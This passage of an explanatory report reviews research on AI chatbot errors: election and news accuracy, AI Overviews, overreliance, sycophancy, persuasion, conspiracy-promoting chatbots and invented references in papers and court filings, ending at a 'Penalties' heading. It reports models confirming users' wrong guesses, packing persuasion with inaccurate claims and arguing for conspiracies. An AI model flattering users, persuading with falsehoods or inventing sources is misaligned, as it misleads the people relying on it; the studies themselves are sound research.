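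Journalists are well placed to spot errors about their own countries, but they also had a stake in the result because their employers compete with the assistants for readers. The EBU was also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. The results showed some improvement over a BBC study from February 2025, and the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The assistants have changed a lot since October 2025, so the study's figures are a poor guide to how they perform now.

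Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a more recent test by the company Forum AI, in which researchers put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer could fail for showing a clear partisan lean or citing a foreign state-controlled outlet, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts. Such an answer can fail without containing a false claim, so the 90% isn't a factual error rate.

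Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that it would welcome a chance to review the data behind the results and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed (The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026)). Its reply addresses the charge of bias more than the factual errors.

Questions about how to vote have definite answers, but the answers depend on place and date. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ between American states, counties and precincts, and change with each election. A model can therefore give a voter a wrong answer that would be correct for another state or year.

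The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of the answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. This included 16% that were incomplete or unclear, 6% that were inaccurate and 6% that were outdated. ISD considers that the inaccurate and outdated answers could mislead people and affect their ability to vote. The model Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, one day late, and a voter who acted on that date would have missed the election.

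Sending people to an official source would limit the damage from such errors. The States United Democracy Center found that AI platforms directed voters to their state's election website in fewer than half of almost 1,000 answers from autumn 2025 and the following winter. Some developers have since added official data. OpenAI said in a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now includes voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials and monitors it for changes. Tests from September or earlier may therefore not describe the answers that ChatGPT users received just before the vote.

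### Why the rates differ

Each of these tests supports at least two different rates, depending on how strictly one counts failures.

| Source | What it tested | Narrower count | Wider count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2 on expert questions, without search | 12% wrong | 21% not fully correct |
| Webb | Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA | 9% wrong | 61% wrong or not fully supported |
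| EBU | Four assistants on news | 20% with major accuracy problems | 45% with any significant issue |
| ISD | Chatbots on voting | 12% inaccurate or outdated | 29% also counting incomplete or unclear |
| Bloomberg Government | Four chatbots on elections | 36% with a factual error | 90% also counting bias and poor sources |

In every row except the top one, the wider count is more than twice the narrower one. Someone who wants to show that chatbots are unreliable can quote the wider count, a company defending its product can quote the narrower one, and both will be quoting the figures correctly. The narrower counts are closer to measuring factuality. The wider ones also include other faults that matter to readers, such as a missing source, so they don't show how often people read something false.

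The narrower counts still differ by a factor of four, partly because the answers differ in length. A SimpleQA question has one short answer, while a summary of an election campaign may contain a dozen claims. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one falsehood (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A chatbot with the same error rate per claim in two tests could therefore look nine times worse in a test with ten-claim answers than in one with single-claim answers. The same effect appears in Oumi's results on grounding. The cited passages supported 67% of the individual claims, but an overview contained about three claims on average, and only 39% of overviews were correct and had every claim supported.

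Search also makes a large difference. In Google's analysis, reported by The Star, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search, compared with 9% for the overviews in Oumi's test. The comparison is rough because Google probably used a weaker version of Gemini 3 in its search engine, as The Decoder notes. Search helps most with settled facts that some web page records correctly. For news and voting rules, the model also has to pick out which of several pages is up to date.

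The same answers can give different error rates depending on how abstentions are counted. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and declines the other 30. Its errors are 10% of all the questions, 14% of those it answered, and 25% of those it didn't get right, which is how AA-Omniscience defines hallucination rate. Oumi's figures involve a less visible choice of this kind, because they leave out searches where Google showed no overview and so in effect declined to answer.

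A change in how often chatbots decline to answer can also look like a change in what they know. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their replies to news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). A chatbot that declined half of the prompts and repeated a falsehood in 35% of its other replies would have an overall rate of about 18%. If it stopped declining and nothing else changed, the rate would rise to 35%. We can't tell from the two totals alone whether the chatbots' judgment got worse or they just declined less often, but users would see more falsehoods either way.

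### From a percentage to a number of false answers

*The New York Times* applied Oumi's result to the more than five trillion searches Google handles each year, and reported tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate assumes that every search produces an overview and is as difficult as a SimpleQA question.

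A fuller version of the calculation is

wrong answers per hour = S × o × e

where S is the number of searches per hour, o is the share that show an overview, and e is the share of those overviews that are wrong. The newspaper's figure requires o to be 100% and e to be 9%. Google doesn't show an overview for every search, and Oumi had to skip some questions for that reason. Many searches aren't questions at all, as when someone types the name of a bank to reach its website.

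The error rate e also has to be an average over searches, not over distinct questions. SimpleQA counts each question once, but people ask Google some questions millions of times. Common questions tend to have many good web pages about them, so e is probably well below 9% for the average search. The table shows how much the result depends on these two quantities, using values that are only illustrative apart from the 9%.

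| Searches with an overview (o) | Overviews that are wrong (e) | Wrong answers per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 25% | 9% | 13 million |
| 25% | 1% | 1.4 million |
| 5% | 0.1% | 29,000 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 1,800. The uncertainty from Oumi's sample size is trivial by comparison. With 1,609 searches, chance could move the 9% by about 1.4 points in either direction, which would change the newspaper's figure by about eight million. The Decoder's more cautious "millions of wrong answers every hour" fits the middle rows and is plausible, but Oumi's test can't confirm it because Oumi didn't measure o or e for ordinary searches.

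Even an accurate count of wrong answers would include some that users ignored or recognized as wrong. When the data analyst Stephen Punwasi asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the answer said there were no credible reports of his death. A *Daily Mail* headline about his death appeared directly below it.

The Decoder points out that Oumi also didn't test what users would have learned from ordinary search results. If b is the error rate of those results, the number of additional wrong answers is S × o × (e − b). Suppose that a quarter of searches show an overview and 1% of the overviews are wrong. Overviews then add about 285,000 wrong answers an hour if ordinary results would have misled people 0.8% of the time, but prevent about 710,000 an hour if that rate is 1.5%. To find out which is closer to the truth, a researcher would have to give the same everyday questions to two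 groups of people, one with overviews and one without, and compare their answers.

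## When people believe a false answer

If an AI wrongly tells a visitor that a museum closes on Mondays, the visitor may believe it, doubt it or phone to check. The answer counts as one error in the error rate in all three cases, but only a visitor who believes it turns up on the wrong day.

Most of what people know, they learned from others. Hardly anyone has measured the distance to the Moon, and people know their own birthdays only because somebody told them. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony. In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that listeners should trust testimony only as far as experience has shown it to be reliable. Thomas Reid held that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it.

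On either view, listeners need a way to tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones. They consider a speaker's track record, what the speaker stands to gain, and signs of doubt such as hesitation. In older experiments that Jones, Wong and colleagues discuss in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied more on human advisers who had been accurate before. An adviser also revealed a lack of knowledge by giving a very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020 for the date of a historical event.

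A chatbot gives few of the cues people use to judge whether a speaker is reliable. Its users seldom learn whether last month's answers were right, and a good record in arithmetic is weak evidence that it will be right about museum hours. It gains nothing from sending a visitor to a museum on the wrong day, but its developer may have trained it to please users. Its wording can be equally confident whether its answer has a probability of 0.6 or 0.97. It can also produce fluent detail without the knowledge a person would usually need.

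### When fewer errors lead to more false beliefs

The first two shares in the earlier formula for uncorrected falsehoods, e and a, give the chance that an answer leaves someone with a false belief:

P(false belief) = e × a

The share of answers that produce false beliefs is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people accept, so halving the error rate reduces false beliefs only if the share accepted less than doubles. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and its users, who are used to mistakes, accept 30% of its errors. Then 6% of its answers produce false beliefs. If a new version is wrong only 10% of the time, but users have stopped checking and accept 80% of its errors, that figure rises to 8%.

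The new version may still be better. If users accepted 60% of the old version's true answers and accept 90% of the new one's, they end up with 81 true beliefs per hundred answers, up from 48, and the false share of the answers they believe falls from 11% to 9%. This is a clear gain for someone looking up museum hours, but for a nurse looking up doses, the two extra false beliefs per hundred answers could outweigh it.

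Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a wrong output they could have checked. The example assumes that overreliance grows as a system improves, which experiments can test.

### How much a track record matters

Jones and colleagues had students answer 30 questions with two options each, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rate their confidence. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. For each student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

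The experiments differed in whether students learned the right answer after each conversation and in how sure they were about the last question. The table gives the share of students who adopted the adviser's answer in the last conversation.

| Students | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure, learned the answers (123 people) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
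| Unsure, did not learn them (128) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, learned the answers (106) | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct, did not learn them (97) | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Because the unsure students had so little confidence in their own answers, the researchers expected about 40% of them to switch by chance, compared with about 3% of the sure students. Students who learned the right answers relied less on an adviser with a bad record. For those who didn't, the record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance.

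This supports only part of the worked example. When people got no feedback, their acceptance didn't depend on the adviser's accuracy, so halving the error rate should halve the false beliefs. With feedback, better accuracy raised acceptance, but by less than the example requires. Among unsure students whose adviser argued for a false answer, 71% accepted it if the adviser had been right half the time, and 96% if it had always been right. That is an increase of about a third, based on only 45 people. A few conversations in one sitting may also build less trust than months of use.

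People trusted the model before it had established a good record. In a fourth experiment, 263 American adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. In the first conversation, when the adviser disagreed with them, 83% switched to GPT-5's answer and 50% to a human's. This pattern is closer to Reid's account than to Hume's, since trust started high and fell only when people saw errors.

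Knowing the subject helped people somewhat in telling true arguments from false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimate that people who were 90% confident of their answer were 17 percentage points more likely to yield to a true argument than to a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. But 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and people mostly consult a chatbot about things they don't know.

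The percentages don't carry over to ordinary use. GPT-4.5 argued for falsehoods on purpose, whereas a chatbot that gets a museum's closing day wrong does so by accident. Also, nobody paid the students for being right, and someone with money at stake might check the answer. A museum visitor, however, has no answer of their own to defend, and might accept the wrong day more readily than a student gave up a considered answer.

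### Confidence without discovery

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. The researchers adapted a game from the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 experiment. Each of 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them a new example, and the researchers varied how it chose the example.

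| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A chatbot given no special instruction had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. When the researchers told the chatbot to compliment people's thinking but didn't tell it how to choose examples, 11.8% of participants found the rule.

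Batista and Griffiths argue that this would happen even to a perfectly rational person. Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and considers this as likely as the true rule. For illustration, say 10 sequences fit the guess and 100 fit the true rule, including those 10. If examples were chosen at random, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 would be 1 in 10 under the guess and 1 in 100 under the true rule, so seeing it should raise confidence in the guess from 50% to 91%. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the guess would offer such a sequence whichever rule was true, so the example is not evidence for the guess. A participant who doesn't know how the chatbot chooses becomes more confident anyway, whereas a random example of the true rule would have refuted the guess nine times in ten.

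The general result is that, on average over people's guesses and the examples they get,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any possible rule, d₀ is the evidence a person starts with, and d₁ is the chatbot's example. On average, the example brings a group of rational people no closer to the truth, although individual members become more confident in whatever they guessed.

About 70% of those who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but they became less confident in their guesses. The size of that drop is uncertain, because 16% of this group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess. The game is also abstract, and nobody had a stake in the answer. Still, it shows an effect that the formula e × a leaves out. The chatbot that confirmed guesses was instructed to keep every example within the true rule, so e was zero, yet confidence in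 wrong guesses rose.

### Persuasion and accuracy

A developer who wants a model to persuade people politically has a reason to care more about whether they believe its claims than whether the claims are true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 19 models in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the participant to adopt a position on one of 707 political issues. They measured opinions on a 100-point scale and compared them with those of a control group. They also used AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, after validating its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

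Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as it could shifted opinions by 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals. This instruction also made the models less accurate. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, 62% of claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions, while the number of claims per conversation rose from under 10 to more than 25.

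The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. This combination would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up. A conversation would contain 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, in the average set-up. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

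The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion, and adding the number of false claims didn't improve the prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also links persuasion to the number of claims, and reports that limiting how much the AI could write made it only as persuasive as the human experts. Accuracy may fall because a model told to produce more and more facts runs out of good ones, and a person in a nine-minute conversation can't check two dozen claims.

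A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion. But they were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot.

### Correcting false beliefs

If many relevant facts can persuade people, they should also be able to correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, far more than such corrections usually achieve.

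To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one possible cause at a time. Among 1,290 American believers, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The drop was about as large as in the standard conversation when participants knew in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds, when it aimed only to inform, and when its replies were half as long.

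In a second experiment with 903 people, the conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, while a chat about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs lowered it by 1.4. A single tailored message lowered it by 11.8 points. These are large effects for a few minutes' reading, but only 23% of the believers who had the full conversation ended up thinking the theory more likely false than true.

The method also works on new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments with 472 and 1,042 Americans in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Talking to a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs more than an unrelated chat or a fact sheet did. One to two months later, only some analyses still found lower belief in other conspiracy theories.

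In all these experiments the chatbot argued against the conspiracy, so they don't show that truth gives a chatbot an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue both for and against conspiracy theories. Their 3,996 participants each chose a theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o, as OpenAI released it, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. In an earlier run with the model's safeguards removed, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it.

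Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left the decrease at 11.0 points. Among newer models told to argue for conspiracies, GPT-5.2 mostly refused, and people who talked to it believed them less afterward. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The spread of false beliefs in these conversations therefore depended more on the model than on the listener's ability to spot a falsehood.

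A model can mislead people with accurate statements. Even when instructed to be truthful, GPT-4o somewhat raised people's belief in a false conclusion, largely by arranging true facts to suggest it. Checking each claim separately would miss this, as well as the true but misleading reply that a candidate "was never convicted of fraud".

False beliefs that a chatbot had just produced were easy to reverse. In the run without safeguards, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the researchers knew who had been misled and corrected them within minutes, which doesn't happen when someone asks a chatbot a question at home.

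After conversations arguing against a conspiracy theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour also fell, by 24 percentage points. Conversations promoting the theory raised that share by at most 9 points, and the rise could be due to chance. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that fewer false beliefs may reach other people than the changes in private belief would imply.

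### Warnings, citations and signs of doubt

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Jones and colleagues gave every student a similar warning that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically. About nine in ten unsure students who received no feedback still adopted the adviser's answer. The study had no group without the warning, so the warning may have had some effect, but much overreliance remained.

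People also accept answers from chatbots they rate as unreliable. Students who had watched the adviser get four questions wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of the unsure students still accepted its fifth answer. A survey of trust alone would have suggested that they had stopped relying on it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations use to give advice. They distinguish between suspecting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which studies often conflate. Most studies measure only whether users act on the answer. Few have observed people using an organisation's own chatbot, so most of the evidence comes from quizzes, search tasks and simulated advice.

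General warnings did poorly. In a randomised trial with medical students, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, an advance warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI in general, but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they read.

In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation makes it feel complete. The benefit of citations is probably smaller outside the laboratory, since few people click through to sources and the cited pages often don't support the whole answer.

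Making people warier of all answers equally leads them to reject true ones as well as false ones. In a study with 400 participants, Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but participants generally got no better at judging when to rely on the model. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a warning lowers acceptance of all its answers by ten percentage points, people accept one fewer false answer and nine fewer true ones per hundred.

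People already miss many correct answers that language models could give them. In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using their usual sources.

Signs of doubt help when they vary with the chance of error. Steyvers and colleagues found that people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when the wording of an answer matched the model's actual confidence. Cabrera and colleagues found that descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared risky and safe topics within one experiment, so it remains unclear whether people would check more where the risk is greater. But a museum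 visitor can learn what to check from a note that the chatbot often gets opening hours wrong, and not from "can make mistakes", which applies to everything the chatbot writes.

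## False references in science, courts and government

A false AI answer can outlast the conversation it came from and spread once somebody puts it into a research paper, a court filing or an official report, because other people build on these records without checking them again. A biologist who cites fifty papers hasn't repeated their experiments and may have read only summaries of some. Research and law depend on this trust because nobody has time to redo all the earlier work.

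Suppose each appearance of an invented reference leads, on average, to m further copies by writers who don't look it up. If m is below 1, the reference will appear an average of 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) times in total, which is 1.25 if m is 0.2 and 5 if m is 0.8. If m is 1 or more, the copies keep accumulating until somebody intervenes. The value of m for references invented by AI is unknown, but there are now good estimates of how many of them enter the research literature.

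Invented references are the easiest hallucinations to count because a catalogue search is usually enough to find out whether a cited work exists. However, the count is a limited measure of a text's accuracy, because a sentence with an invented reference may still be true, and a real work may be cited for a claim it doesn't support.

### Invented references in research papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit so far, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from the servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The rest came from PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed articles in biology and medicine.

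The researchers first searched for each title in two large databases of academic work, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and repaired titles that the software had extracted badly. That left 1.54% without a match. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles and labeled those they still couldn't verify "unmatched".

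An unmatched reference isn't necessarily an invented one. Some works are missing from every database, and authors made typing errors long before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the period before chatbots as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they attribute the excess to AI. In simplified form,

invented references ≈ n × (u − u₀)

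where n is the number of references in a month, u is the share that is unmatched, and u₀ is the share that was unmatched before chatbots. If 800,000 references appear in a month, 0.9% are unmatched and the old share was 0.5%, about 3,200 are probably inventions. The method estimates their number without identifying any of them.

| Collection | References checked | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated inventions that month |
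| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 44 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 27 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journals) | 19 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

An estimated 146,932 invented references appeared in these four collections in 2025. The data end in August, so the figure assumes that the trend continued for the last four months. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined only a random tenth of recent papers, but the sample is large enough that this has little effect on the estimate. Invented references are rare, at about one in 256 references on arXiv and one in 52 on SSRN.

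The estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. If authors began citing more works that the databases don't cover, the method would count the increase as AI inventions. If ordinary errors rose by 0.1 percentage points, the estimated rate for PubMed Central would fall from 0.27% to 0.17%, but the rate for SSRN would hardly change. A large coincidental change is unlikely because the data were stable for nearly three years before the rise.

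Other features of the method push the estimate down. It tests only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors passes. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so it can miss the invented references that other authors have copied most often. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound, which is probably right.

### Who cites them and who gets the credit

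The invented references are spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few with wholly invented bibliographies. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. SSRN is a partial exception, because the share of papers with mostly unmatched references rose by 2 points there.

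One would expect this pattern if authors ask a model for references and paste in some of the results. In experiments cited by Zhao and colleagues, models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they supplied. At the 20% rate, each invented reference in a paper would come with about four real ones that a model also chose. If 0.39% of references on arXiv are invented, that would imply that models chose about 2% of all references there without anyone checking them. Newer models invent a smaller share of references, so the same number of inventions would imply even more unchecked references.

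The evidence that AI caused the rise is strong but indirect. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same is true of individual papers. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which routinely produce references.

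Less experienced researchers cite invented works more often. The audit compared papers containing unmatched references with papers from the same field and period, and counted the papers each last-named author had published up to 2022. Those who cited invented works had 62% fewer earlier papers on arXiv and 73% fewer on SSRN. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that AI helps inexperienced or careless authors produce more papers. The increase may also partly reflect normal career progress, since people who had barely started in 2022 would be publishing more three years later anyway.

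Invented references also affect who gets credit. Many name authors who don't exist, but the real researchers named in them have on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. Men's names are also more common, by 6.4 percentage points. This fits the way models produce text, because a name that appears often in the training data is a likely continuation after the title of a paper in that field. In papers that contain invented references, the real references also favour prominent researchers. If models chose many of those, they affect who gets cited much more than the number of invented references suggests.

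### What moderators and journals catch

arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission is suitable for the server, and they don't systematically check its references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were inventions, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of all invented references passed moderation, because the moderators accept most submissions. The two figures are consistent if rejected manuscripts contain around 6% of all submitted references.

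Peer review removes few of the invented references that remain after moderation. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The true figure could be lower, because some unmatched references are to real but obscure works that editors have no reason to delete. If both rates applied to the same papers, about two thirds of invented references would get through moderation and peer review (0.788 × 0.853 = 0.67).

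A journal's prestige offers limited protection against invented references. The rate was highest in the least influential tenth of biomedical journals and lowest in the most influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

When a published paper cites an invented work, that work can get an entry in Google Scholar. An author who later searches for the title finds the entry, which seems to confirm that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries in all four collections, and they warn that future models may learn the same invented references from their training text.

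### When a model supplies the references

The audit of published papers counts the false references that remain after authors, moderators and editors have had a chance to check. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the civil engineer M. Z. Naser tested references straight from the models. Ten models produced 69,557 references in response to prompts about structural engineering, climate, biomedicine and AI. Software compared each reference with three databases and scored the match from 0 to 100, giving 60% of the weight to the title and 20% each to the authors and the year. References that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated.

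By that standard, between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of a model's references were hallucinated. These rates are probably much too high. Of the "hallucinated" references, 58% scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model with web search check 75 references in that range, it found that 71 were genuine. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall rate from 42% to 17%, and Haiku's from 57% to 23%. Only 6% of the hallucinated references resembled no real work, and most of the others were slightly garbled versions of real titles.

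The models were small or mid-sized and had no access to search, so the rates don't describe the best current products. The differences between topics are more likely to hold for those products too. Models did best on AI research, which is plentiful online, and worst on structural engineering. They also did worse when asked for recent work than when asked for classic papers. Both results fit the theory that models guess more about facts that appear rarely in their training text.

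Naser also concludes that hallucinated references are "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", because the models produced none in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request references. But those prompts told the models not to cite any papers. The result shows that the models followed this instruction, but not what they would do if a prompt didn't mention references.

The most useful finding is that titles supplied by more than one model were much more likely to be real. A title supplied by only one model matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles supplied by two models and 95.6% for those supplied by three or more. Repetition within one model showed a similar pattern. Of the references that appeared in one of three attempts, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Invented references vary from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek's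 invented birthdays did, while well-known papers recur.

Filtering references by agreement between models also removes real works that only one model cites. An author who kept only references that three models all gave would have a reliable list of famous papers. In Naser's data, the typical real reference was to a paper with several hundred citations or more, in fields where the median was between 50 and 100. A catalogue search is a better test because it can confirm an obscure paper as easily as a famous one.

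### A precedent that did not exist

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) reviewed a decision to prosecute a boy for an offence he had allegedly committed at age 11. The prosecutor decided to continue, and the written reasons referred three times to a Court of Appeal case, *R v J*, that does not exist. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

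Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the error came to light in October, after the CPS disclosed the written reasons to the boy's lawyers. Within about a week, the prosecutor signed a witness statement saying they had meant to cite *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in the written reasons weren't in that case either.

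The High Court gave judgment on 29 October. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes the judges as calling the explanation "unsatisfactory" but giving a "firm answer" that it made no difference to the outcome. They reasoned that the outcome depended on whether the principles in the written reasons were wrong in law, whatever source the prosecutor had named. Several of those principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others.

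That reasoning distinguishes a false reference from a false claim, and it is sound about the outcome. But references should let readers check a decision without redoing it, and for more than five months this one didn't. The boy's lawyers had to show both that the case was missing and that its absence mattered.

The judgment doesn't mention AI. *The Guardian* reported that it understood the prosecutor had searched the internet and found the case in an AI summary. The CPS said only that the error came from legal research on the internet. It was the service's second such case in 2026. In July, the CPS admitted that it had put AI-generated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal, although the errors were discovered before the hearing.

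### How many cases there are

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps the main list of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin). It normally includes a case only if a court has found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on hallucinated material. The list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

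The number of cases Charlotin logged each quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The first part of the fourth quarter had 117, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to around 200. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Part of the fall may disappear as late reports come in. The company Vaquill recorded 2,184 cases on the list on 10 October, so Charlotin added 150 over the next six weeks. If only 117 cases belonged to the fourth quarter, at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. The drop of about 19% between the first and third quarters is more certain than the apparent halving since then, and it occurred even though AI use grew.

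Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", which is fair given how many documents people file in court each year. But the list leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that appear in decisions courts don't publish. About two thirds of the cases are American, partly because American court documents are easier to find.

In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes several. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented. In an assault case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a statement from the victim's mother that would get "the highest sentence" and make the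 judge weep. A catalogue search would have exposed the invented ruling, but it could not show whether the statement reflected the mother's feelings.

### Penalties

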